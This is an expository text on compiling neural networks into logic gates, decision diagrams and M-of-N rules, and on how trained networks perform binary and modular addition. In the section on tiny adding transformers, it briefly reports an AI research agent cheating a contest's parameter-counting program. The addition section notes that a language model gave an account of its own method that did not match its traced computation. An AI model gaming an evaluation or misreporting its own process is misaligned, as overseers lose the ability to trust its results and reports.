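Written as formulas, the final circuits are short enough for a person to read easily. They contain 9.8 variables and operators on average, compared with 11.8 in the formulas that defined the tasks. Nobody had simplified the original formulas, so the difference doesn't mean that the model found especially clever circuits.

The paper calls the model's reasoning "certifiable", but the guarantee is only that the result is a valid circuit. An untrained model also produces a valid circuit every time, and that circuit is almost always wrong. The paper also proves that the model can represent any Boolean function, but the proof builds the gates row by row from the truth table, which takes 2,047 gates for a function of eight bits.

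### From a threshold unit to a decision diagram

For networks of threshold units, translation after training can be exact. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, start with a unit that has three binary inputs and outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

The rule A + B − C ≥ 1 has the same truth table and is easier to work with.

They turn each unit into a binary decision diagram, which is a flow chart for a Boolean function. Each node reads one input and has two outgoing arrows, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path ends at an output of 0 or 1. To build the diagram, a program goes through the inputs in a fixed order and keeps track of the weighted sum so far. Paths that reach the same sum after the same number of inputs can share a node, because the remaining inputs will affect them in the same way.

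| Inputs read | Sum so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Read A |
| A = 0 | 0 | Read B |
| A = 1 | 1 | Read B |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | Output 0, because C cannot raise the sum |
| Exactly one of A and B is 1 | 1 | Read C, then output 1 if C = 0 and 0 if C = 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 2 | Output 1, because C can only lower the sum to 1 |

Only four of these six situations require reading another input, so the diagram has four nodes. The same function can be written as a formula with gates:

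(NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B).

Any decision diagram can be turned into gates mechanically. A node that reads x and leads to f₁ when x is 1 and to f₀ when x is 0 becomes (x AND f₁) OR (NOT x AND f₀).

The saving is much larger for units with many inputs. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when at least 60 of its 100 inputs are on. Each node in the diagram only has to record how many ones and zeros have been read so far. Reading can stop at the 60th one, when the output must be 1, or at the 41st zero, when it must be 0. That leaves 60 possible counts of ones (0 to 59) and 41 of zeros (0 to 40), so the diagram needs 60 × 41 = 2,460 nodes, compared with about 10³⁰ rows in the truth table. For "at least M of N", the number of nodes is M × (N − M + 1), which gives 4 for "at least 2 of 3".

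Unequal weights produce more distinct sums, so fewer paths can share nodes. Shi and colleagues show that if the weights and threshold are whole numbers, the number of nodes grows no faster than n × W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the sizes of the weights and the threshold. Multiplying decimal weights by a power of ten can make them whole, but each extra digit makes W about ten times larger. For arbitrary weights, the best general limit they give grows like 2ⁿᐟ², which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs.

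They tested the effect of precision by training single units to tell handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives each unit 256 inputs. Units with weights rounded to two digits classified 98.6% of the test images correctly, and units with one-digit weights about 97.8%. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. In practice, a diagram for a unit of this size exactly translates a rounded copy of the unit. The loss of accuracy is small here, but the copy may still disagree with the original on some images.

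### Joining the units

After translating every unit into a circuit, a program can connect the circuits in the same way as the units in the network. Each unit's output then corresponds to one wire, so the result is a full gate-level description of the network. Forcing a unit to 0 or 1 has the same effect as forcing its wire to that value. The mapping claim is therefore true by construction for networks of threshold units.

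However, the joined circuit is hard to analyse. Even checking whether any input makes it output 1 can take exponential time. Shi and colleagues therefore compile it into a single sentential decision diagram, which generalises the ordered binary decision diagram and can be exponentially smaller. The program works from the inputs towards the output and builds each gate's diagram by combining the diagrams of the gate's inputs. Combining two diagrams of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t, so the sizes can multiply over many steps.

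Compilation also removes the hidden units. For the network of three threshold units that computes XOR from an OR and an AND, the compiled diagram has three nodes, which test a and then b. None of them represents the OR or the AND. A network that computed XOR with different hidden units would have the same diagram. *BDD4BNN* (2021) credits the computer scientist Randal Bryant with showing that each Boolean function has only one fully simplified decision diagram for a fixed order of inputs. Diagrams can therefore be used to check whether two networks compute the same function. But they don't preserve how each network computes it, so the compiled diagram supports only the table claim, even though the joined circuit it came from supports the mapping claim.

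Gradient descent can't train threshold units directly, so Shi and colleagues trained their networks with sigmoid units and then replaced these with threshold units. The translation into logic gates is exact for the network after the replacement, which isn't quite the network they trained.

Only some networks still work after this kind of replacement. In the small XOR network, only the output for 1, 1 changes, from 0 to −1, so a cut-off at one half still gives XOR. The ReLU network that compares two majorities stops working, because its answer depends on the sizes of its hidden values. After the replacement, its output unit receives 1 − 1 = 0 whenever u − v and u + v are both nonzero, whatever the right answer is.

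### Binarised networks and hardware

Binarised networks restrict the weights as well as the activations to −1 and +1. Multiplying two such numbers gives +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, which is what an XNOR gate computes. A binarised unit therefore counts how many inputs agree with their weights, and outputs +1 if the count is high enough. This is an "at least M of N" function, so the formula for the number of nodes applies. A unit with 4,096 inputs needs up to 2,048 × 2,049 nodes, or about 4.2 million.

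*NullaNet* (Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram, 2018) describes an earlier binarised network with three hidden layers of 4,096 units each. It correctly classifies 99.04% of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary network with two hidden layers of 512 units each reaches 99.13%. Binarising makes each unit simpler, but the network needs many more units to be equally accurate. Separate diagrams for the units in one of the binarised network's later hidden layers could have about 17 billion nodes in total.

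NullaNet restricts the activations but lets the weights take any value. During training, the network's output is calculated with threshold units, but the weight changes are calculated as if each unit's output rose steadily between −1 and 1. This gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

For a unit with few inputs, NullaNet writes out the truth table and passes it to software that engineers use to simplify chip designs. The software also looks for logic that several units in a layer can share. In one small example, sharing reduces the number of gates from 13 to 7.

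A unit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input patterns, too many for a full truth table. NullaNet instead records the unit's output only for patterns that occur while the network processes its training data. With 60,000 training examples, a unit in a fully connected layer receives at most 60,000 different patterns. The software sets the outputs for all other patterns to whatever makes the circuit small. Typically, an unseen pattern gets the same output as similar patterns that did occur.

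The circuit then agrees with the unit on the training data but can differ from it on other inputs, so it is no longer a translation of the unit. A researcher who studied the circuit could find behaviour that the network doesn't have. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) lists approximate inference as one of NullaNet's limitations and notes that the method has been applied only to fully connected networks.

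Approximation is acceptable in NullaNet because its purpose is to make networks run faster and use less energy. A circuit of gates has no weights to fetch from memory, and fetching them uses far more energy than the arithmetic does. The first and last layers keep their ordinary arithmetic because their inputs or outputs aren't bits. Later work has also concentrated on hardware. *Efficient Compilation and Mapping of Fixed Function Combinational Logic* (2022) maps logic of the kind NullaNet produces onto digital signal processors. The 2025 survey covers networks built for FPGAs, chips made of small lookup tables that engineers can reprogram. In both cases, people need the circuit to run efficiently but don't need to read it.

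Researchers have also continued to work on decision diagrams, mainly to check networks. *BDD4BNN* uses the diagrams to measure properties of binarised networks, and *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) offers another way to build them for threshold units.

### Rules that keep the threshold

The three-input unit above outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and NOT C are true. As with the unit that counts to 60, this rule is easier to understand than the gates that replace it.

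Researchers have tried to extract rules from networks since the late 1980s, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review. Early methods searched for sets of inputs that were enough to switch a unit on, and wrote each set as a separate rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, give an example in which this approach produces four rules for a unit A. Under these rules, A is on if B, C and D are all true, or if any two of them are true and E is false. They replace the four rules with the single rule "If 3 of { B, C, D, not(E)} then A."

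Writing "at least 60 of these 100 inputs are on" as separate rules would take about 1.4 × 10²⁸ rules, one for each way to choose 60 inputs. Towell and Shavlik's version of the older search had to limit the number of rules. It found about 300 for each of two molecular biology problems, and they say that reproducing the networks more accurately would have taken many more.

Their method, MofN, starts by grouping the connections into a unit that have similar weights, and gives every connection in a group the group's average weight. It then removes groups that don't affect the result, retrains the biases to repair any damage, and writes what remains as a rule. Suppose a unit has weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 for B, C and D, −2.0 for E and 0.1 for F, with a threshold of 3. The weights for B, C and D all become 2. Without F, the possible sums are −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and adding 0.1 never carries one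 of them past 3, so F can go. The rule is now

2B + 2C + 2D − 2E ≥ 3.

Writing −2E as 2(1 − E) − 2 and moving the −2 to the other side gives 2 × (B + C + D + NOT E) ≥ 5, so at least three of B, C, D and NOT E must be true. In this example, the rule gives the same output as the original unit for every input.

In general it need not. MofN also removes any group of connections that doesn't affect the unit on the training examples, even if it would on other inputs. Towell and Shavlik say that errors in extracted rules usually come from many weak connections acting together. They also assume that every unit's activation is close to 0 or 1. They can encourage this by making the sigmoid steeper, but the assumption rules out units like h.

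A reader also needs to know what the conditions in a rule mean. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from rules that people had written, so most hidden units had a meaning before training, and they found that training usually preserved these meanings. In a network that starts with random weights, "at least three of units 14, 37, 52 and not 60" is a short rule, but it explains little until someone works out what those units respond to.

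*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applied M-of-N rules, which it describes as forgotten since the early days of the field, to image networks. The units in these networks have graded outputs, so the method has to set a cut-off for each unit before extracting rules. Binarised networks don't need this step because every unit is already an exact M-of-N rule. But N is the number of inputs, so a unit in the large MNIST network gives a rule with 4,096 conditions.

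### What a compiled network can tell us

Compiled diagrams can answer questions that ordinary testing cannot settle. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to tell zeros from ones in the 16 × 16 digit images. The network has 59 units, arranged as a 7 × 7 grid, a 3 × 3 grid and one output unit, and it was 98.74% accurate. Its compiled diagram has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections.

For an image that the network had correctly classified as a zero, they used the diagram to find the smallest set of pixels that guarantees this classification. The set contained three white pixels. With those fixed, the network outputs "zero" for all 2²⁵³ ways of filling in the rest of the image. They then kept the three pixels and changed the others so that the image looked like a one, and the network still output "zero". This shows that the network relies on a few pixels and does not depend on the overall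 shape of a zero.

The diagram also showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image never affects the network's output. Only one unit in the second layer depends on these pixels, and the output doesn't depend on that unit. Someone looking at the weights would see connections from these pixels and could easily assume they mattered.

The team also trained two networks with the same layout, but different random seeds, to tell ones from twos.

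| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in compiled diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Pixel changes needed to flip the answer, average over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| The same, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| The same, maximum over all possible images | 27 | 13 |

The diagram lets us calculate the exact average over all 2²⁵⁶ images, which would be impossible by testing each one. But almost all of those images look like random noise, so the figures for test images are a better guide to how the networks would handle real digits. The gap between the two networks is smaller on test images, although Network 1 is still clearly harder to fool.

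Some questions don't require compilation. A SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a logical formula, can check how many pixel changes would flip the answer for a particular image. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that solvers can handle larger networks than their method. The compiled diagram is most useful for questions that involve counting over all inputs, such as those answered by the averages in the table.

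The diagrams are hard to read. The researchers learned about their networks by running calculations on the diagrams and drawing the results as images. They didn't explain what individual nodes stood for, and the diagram for zeros and ones has 100 times as many nodes as the network has units. A patient person could trace every path through the 203-node diagram, but would find only tests on pixels, not the hidden units that the network uses to reach its answer.

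## What do networks learn when they are trained to add?

It is easier to judge what a network has learned when the task is addition than when it is classifying digits. We know several circuits for addition and can check every step of an explanation with numbers. Nobody knows the right way to tell a zero from a one in an image, so it is hard to say whether a digit classifier's hidden units do anything sensible. In 2023 the programmer Casey Primozic trained a small network to add binary numbers. He expected it to use a circuit of logic gates, but it used a different method.

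### Waves instead of carries

Primozic describes the experiment in a blog post, *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*. The network receives two 8-bit numbers, with each 0 coded as −1 and each 1 as +1. It has to output the last eight bits of the sum, so totals of 256 or more wrap around. For example, 75 + 214 is 289, so the correct output is 289 − 256 = 33.

He expected the network to use its units as gates and connect them into something like a chain of full adders. Adding 255 and 1 sends a carry through all eight columns, so he thought the network might need at least eight layers. He began with five layers and several thousand parameters (weights and biases), and almost every training run produced a perfect or nearly perfect adder. He then removed layers and units until he had three layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, with 204 + 130 + 88 = 422 parameters.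 This network could still learn to add perfectly, although fewer training runs succeeded.

The 12 first-layer units use the response curve from *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, which Primozic had designed so that one unit could compute XOR. The other units use tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. Many weights ended up close to round values such as 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so he repeatedly set them to those values and continued training. A pattern then emerged. One of the first-layer units has a bias of −0.061 and these weights:

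| Bit worth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.061 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second number | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

(The post prints its sample inputs with the highest bit first, but the weights make sense only if the lowest bit comes first.)

The weights double from each bit to the next. The same is true in a digital-to-analog converter, which turns stored music into a voltage for a loudspeaker: each bit adds twice as much voltage as the bit below it. Apart from the minus sign, the unit's weighted sum measures the total of the two numbers up to the column worth 16. The unit computes this total in one step, without working out any carries.

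Primozic plotted the outputs of several first-layer units as the total increased. The outputs rose and fell like sine waves, with periods of 4, 8 and 32 in the plots he shows. The later layers mostly combine these waves and flatten their peaks and troughs, which brings the final outputs close to −1 or +1.

### How a wave gives the right bit

As you count upwards in binary, the bit worth 16 is 0 for sixteen numbers, 1 for the next sixteen, then 0 again, and so on. Plotted against the number, it is a square wave. The other bits are also square waves, with blocks of different lengths.

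An output bit in a sum depends only on its own column and the columns to its right. To find it, we can add the parts of the two numbers up to that column, divide the total by the column's worth and drop the remainder. This gives a block number from 0 to 3, and the output bit is 1 if the block number is odd. For 75 + 214, or 01001011 + 11010110, the results are:

| Column worth | Part of 75 | Part of 214 | Total | Block | Output bit |
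|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| 32 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 75 | 86 | 161 | 2 | 0 |
| 128 | 75 | 214 | 289 | 2 | 0 |

The output is 00100001, which is 33. Wrapping around takes no extra computation, because the network has no output for the bit worth 256.

Primozic's response curve fits this task well. In its simplest form, it is −1 for sums of −3 or less, rises to +1 at −1, falls to −1 at 1, and rises to +1 at 3, crossing zero at −2, 0 and 2. Suppose a unit has the weights in the table above, rounded to 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for both numbers, and a bias of −1/16. If t is the total up to the column worth 16, the unit's sum is t/8 − 63/16.

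| Total t | Unit's sum | Sign of output | Bit worth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | −3.94 to −2.06 | − | 0 |
| 16 to 31 | −1.94 to −0.06 | + | 1 |
| 32 to 47 | 0.06 to 1.94 | − | 0 |
| 48 to 62 | 2.06 to 3.81 | + | 1 |

A single unit can therefore get this output bit right for every pair of numbers. For 75 + 214, t is 33 and the unit's sum is 0.19, so the output is negative, which stands for 0. One of the trained unit's weights is −1 instead of 1, which shifts its sum up or down by 2. This is half a wave, so the unit's output always has the opposite sign. A later unit can correct this with a negative weight.

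Some trace of the carries remains. The block numbers for 75 + 214 are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2, which are the column totals in a ripple-carry adder, including the incoming carries. In the rounded unit, the weighted sum is above zero whenever the column produces a carry. But the response curve then gives blocks 0 and 2 the same sign, so the unit's output no longer shows whether there was a carry, and a researcher could not test the unit by switching a carry on or off. The natural gate-level description has one wide gate for each output bit, instead of the five small gates in a full adder.

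### Was the wave built in?

The experiment shows that a network can learn to add with waves when its units already have a wave-shaped response, but not that networks prefer waves to carries. Primozic's curve looks like one period of a flattened sine wave, and its three zero crossings provide the four blocks that an output bit needs. When he used a true sine in the first layer, the network worked in much the same way, and its weights were fractions of π. We would expect such weights because flipping the highest relevant bit has to move the sum by half a cycle, or π. A bit coded as −1 or +1 changes by 2, so its weight should be π/2, and the weights for lower bits should be π/4, π/8 and so on.

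There seems to be no published replication with ReLU or threshold units. A proof in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) shows that a ReLU network can add this way. For whole numbers, ReLU(t − 15) − ReLU(t − 16) is 0 up to 15 and 1 from 16 onwards, so two ReLU units make a step. The bit worth 16 needs a step up at 16, a step down at 32 and another step up at 48, which takes six units. For t = 33, the three steps are 1, 1 and 0, and the bit is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. But these weights were chosen by hand, and gradient descent might not find them, especially since Primozic's curve needs only one unit to compute the same bit.

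His rounding of the weights doesn't explain the doubling, because the weights also doubled in some units where they weren't close to round values. For example, the weights for the three lowest bits of the first number were 0.367, 0.730 and 1.456.

Primozic's accuracy check was less complete than his post suggests. He tested the network on "all 32,385 possible input combinations", but there are 65,536 ordered pairs of 8-bit numbers. There are 32,385 ways to choose two different numbers from 255, so he probably left out one of the 256 values, all doubles such as 75 + 75, and the reverse of every pair. The reversed pairs matter because the network doesn't treat the two numbers identically. He also relied only on the weights and plots of the units' outputs, and did no interventions.

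### Addition on a circle

Networks can also learn waves when none of their units has a wave-shaped response. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units to add modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate token, so the network received no digits or bits and no information about the order of the numbers. It trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs.

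The network turns each number into a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past 113 simply takes the hand around the circle again. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

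sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The network then gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

One frequency would leave several answers almost tied. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores 1.4.

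Nanda and colleagues support this account with interventions. They found that 433 of the 512 units closely follow simple combinations of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing these units' activations with the formulas raised the network's error by only 3% and did not affect its accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. This evidence is much stronger than Primozic's, but it supports a description in terms of angles rather than gates.

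The same network first memorised the training pairs, much like a lookup table, and could not add new ones during the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The wave solution developed between then and about pass 9,400, although accuracy on new pairs stayed low. After that, the network lost its memorised answers and became accurate on pairs it hadn't seen, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The team attributes the change to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The wave solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one, and networks trained without weight decay or a similar rule did not switch. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats modular addition as a competition between a memorising solution and a trigonometric one.

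Other networks use the circle differently. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), researchers had found by 2023 that models without attention can add without these trigonometric identities. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas describe a method that averages the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoint lies at the average angle or directly opposite, and doubling its angle gives the angle of a + b either way. If the two points are almost opposite, the midpoint is near the centre and gives only a weak signal. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are almost opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

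A similar idea explains how ReLU units can do modular addition without multiplying anything. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a network in which each hidden unit receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are random shifts. This sum equals

2 cos((wa − wb + φ₁ − φ₂)/2) × cos((wa + wb + φ₁ + φ₂)/2).

The second factor contains half the angle of a + b. A ReLU unit cuts off negative values, which adds waves at other speeds. One of these is twice as fast, so it contains the full angle. Each unit's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). Averaging over many units cancels every term that depends on the random shifts and leaves 4/(3π²) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is about 0.135 for the correct answer and less for any other. The paper proves that with enough units such a network almost certainly gives the right answer. The proof uses chosen weights, so it shows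 that the solution exists. The experiments on trained transformers show that gradient descent can find solutions of this general kind.

### A carry chain in a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and passes an internal state from each step to the next. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks with ReLU units to add two bit strings, one column per step. They looked for the smallest network that made no mistakes on the test data, then used a program to translate it into Python.

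The translation starts with the internal states. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, which the researchers interpreted as the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. Their program tries all 24 ways of assigning these combinations to the clusters and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest code. The code it found follows two rules at each column:

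- The new output bit is a XOR b XOR carry.
- The new carry is 1 if a + b + carry is more than 1, and 0 otherwise.

This is a ripple-carry adder. The carry rule is also a threshold unit, since it outputs 1 when at least two of three bits are 1. Unlike in Primozic's network, each carry is part of a state that the next step reads.

The researchers used proof-checking software to verify that the code adds binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't cover the network itself, whose states are close to the centres of their clusters but not exactly on them, so small errors could in principle build up over a very long addition. An earlier paper, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), describes a network that adds numbers of any length exactly and keeps the carry in a single unit. The training method looked for the network with the shortest overall description, counting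 both the network and its errors. The smaller of its training sets contained 100 pairs of numbers.

Code extraction often failed, even for tasks that looked similar. Michaud and colleagues tried 62 tasks and obtained correct code for 32. The failures included addition in bases 3 to 7, although the networks could add in these bases, since the team had already discarded every task that its networks couldn't learn. Two general problems were that some internal states were too noisy to sort into clean categories and that some networks stored continuous quantities, which the extraction program wasn't designed to handle.

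### Ten-digit addition in tiny transformers

Transformers trained only on addition can handle each digit in a separate parallel stream. *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, first released in 2023, found this in a one-layer model, which used different methods for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

More recent work has focused on making such models small. Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It began when he gave the task to two AI coding agents, which produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. The contest ranks trained models separately from those with weights set directly by people or programs. One version of the leaderboard lists a trained model with 62 parameters and a hand-coded one with 10.

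Smaller models have since beaten both records. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained model with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that designed a 5-parameter model in eight minutes. In its next session, the same agent cheated the program that counts parameters. The counts also depend on each contest's rules. AdderBoard doesn't count fixed codes for token positions, whereas a rival contest's rules, Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, count frozen parameters as well, so these figures are not directly comparable with Primozic's 422.

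The 5-parameter model computes the carry only by reading back the digits it has already written. It can do this without a separate carry signal if it writes the lowest digit first. Suppose a column has the digits x and y, and the model has written z below them. The difference x + y − z is 10 or 9 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it did not. In 47 + 85, for instance, the units column gives 7 + 5 − 2 = 10 and the tens column gives 4 + 8 − 3 = 9, so both produced a carry. A single threshold between 0 and 9 can therefore detect the carry.

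Zarechnev's model also writes the lowest digit first, and he says its two hidden units detect carries. The model failed with only one hidden unit. But his account of the mechanism is inconsistent. In the introduction, he says the model can't pass carries along through its own outputs and has to predict them from the input digits, while in a later section he says it does pass them along through its outputs. On the project page, under the name evindor, he calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

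The model places the ten digits evenly along a 69-degree arc of a circle, so going one step past 9 doesn't lead back to 0. Zarechnev's explanation is that the arc makes the digits easy to tell apart. A circular arrangement alone is therefore weak evidence that a model adds angles, as the network of Nanda and colleagues does.

The 57-parameter model correctly added all 10,000 random pairs and all ten special cases in the AdderBoard test. Random pairs rarely test long carry chains, though. A column passes on an incoming carry without producing one itself only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens for one pair of digits in ten. A carry that starts in the lowest column and travels through the other nine this way occurs in about one random pair in two billion, so only the special cases are likely to test such a chain.

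### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from text, and they often write the highest digit of an answer first. When they do, they can't read back the lower digits, so they have to compute whether a carry will reach that digit before they write anything.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, computes 36 + 59. They found two parallel processes, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit. The second uses what amounts to a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results determine the answer. If the estimate narrows it to the range from 88 to 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. This method doesn't need to represent the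 carry separately, because the estimate rules out 85. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its response described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three openly available models represent a number as a point on a helix. The helix combines the number's size with its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by combining these positions, much as the modular addition network does.

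*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes individual units as following a collection of simple rules of thumb. One unit may respond when a number or the result falls within a certain range, and another when it has a certain remainder. Each unit makes some answers more likely, and their combined effect favors the correct answer. These rules may partly describe the circular mechanism at the level of individual units, since a unit that detects a position on a circle with period 10 will respond to numbers with particular last digits. None of the three studies found a chain of full adders. The models they examined date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may add differently.

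### What decides the method

The response curve affects how many units each method needs, but it does not determine which method a network learns. The transformer that adds modulo 113 and the recurrent networks of Michaud and colleagues all use ReLU units, but the transformer learned to add with waves, while the recurrent networks learned a carry chain.

Depth matters more for carry chains. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) builds gates from ReLU units by hand, and its half adder, which adds two bits without an incoming carry, takes three layers. The longest path through an 8-bit ripple-carry adder is 17 gates, so Primozic's three-layer network had no room for the chain of two-input gates he expected. His larger networks had more room, but he couldn't work out what they were doing. A recurrent network avoids this limit by reusing the same layers for every column,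 and it receives the columns in the order carries travel.

The form of the input also changes what is easy to learn. When each number is a separate token, the network has no bits to feed into gates, and arranging the numbers in a circle suits addition that wraps around. If the input consists of bits, weights that double from one bit to the next give the total immediately. The arrangement of the bits can matter too. *NCPU* (2026) trained neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all use the same small network to update themselves repeatedly from their neighbours. The automata learned 8-bit addition in about 5,100 training steps on average when the two numbers were in adjacent columns, with matching bits side by side. When both numbers were in a single column, none of ten attempts succeeded within 20,000 steps. Both layouts worked for 4-bit numbers, but the single column took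 2.6 times as long.

Whether a network learns to handle carries can depend on its training examples. Zarechnev began training with 80% of the examples chosen to involve many carries and later reduced that share to zero. All three training runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded with this schedule, compared with about one in ten for a similar model trained with fewer such examples.

Researchers can also train a network to produce the carries. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) gives a network the individual steps of a ripple-carry adder as templates. The network alternates between adding bits and moving carries, which takes at most 16 steps for 8-bit numbers. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) trains transformers with about 205,000 parameters on 8- to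 12-bit numbers to predict both the sum bits and every column total, including the incoming carry. The training targets are enough to explain any carries later found inside such a network. Finding carries is more informative when training rewarded only correct sums, as in the recurrent networks of Michaud and colleagues, although the column-by-column input made a carry chain the natural solution there too.

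## Can function be read off the wiring?

Every explanation of an adding network so far has used the network's weights or its activations. A wiring diagram shows which elements connect to which, but not the weights, thresholds, gate types or activations. For many gene networks and parts of the brain, a wiring diagram is the most complete description researchers have, so it matters how much they can learn from one.

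### One wiring, several functions

If a threshold unit gives each of its three inputs a weight of 1, its weighted sum is the number of inputs that are on, so its function depends only on the threshold.

| Inputs that are on | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Function | OR | Majority | AND |

The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases. Writing the weights on the diagram wouldn't help, because they are the same too.

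Two threshold units make a full adder. The first, the majority unit above, outputs the carry. The second, a sum unit from the two-layer adder, outputs 1 if a + b + c − 2 × carry ≥ 1. Changing only the first unit's threshold can make the pair compute a different function.

| Inputs that are on | First unit's threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
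| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Outputs | OR, AND | Carry, sum | AND, OR |

The same wiring can also subtract. Each column subtracts b and the amount c borrowed by the column to its right from a. The column borrows if −a + b + c ≥ 1, and its result bit is 1 if a − b − c + 2 × borrow ≥ 1. This subtractor differs from the adder only in the signs of four weights and in one threshold. A row of eight adders, which adds two 8-bit numbers, therefore has the same wiring diagram as a row of eight subtractors, which subtracts one from the other.

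Wiring rules out some functions, because an output can't depend on an input if no path connects them. In the chain of eight adders, only two input bits have a path to the lowest sum bit, four to the next, and all 16 to the highest. A researcher who noticed this pattern could guess that something passes from column to column, but that happens in subtraction as well as addition.

A fully connected layer lacks even this clue. Each unit receives every output of the previous layer, so the wiring is the same whatever the network learns. Primozic's small adder had the same wiring in failed training runs as in successful ones. A researcher could leave out connections with weights close to zero, but identifying them requires knowing the weights. Weak connections can also matter when many act together, as Towell and Shavlik found when they extracted rules.

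### Chips, where the gate types are known

Engineers who reverse engineer a chip usually work from a netlist, which lists the type of every gate as well as the wiring between gates. A netlist fully determines what the chip does, and a program can simulate it, but it doesn't show which gates form an adder or which wires together carry a number. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of such work, engineers most often identify the parts that process data by looking for similar structures within the circuit.

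Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes present the results of an early project of this kind in *ISCAS High-Level Models*, and described the project in a 1999 article. They studied the ISCAS-85 circuits, which are netlists that researchers use to test methods for designing and checking chips. They divided each netlist into standard blocks and identified what the blocks do.

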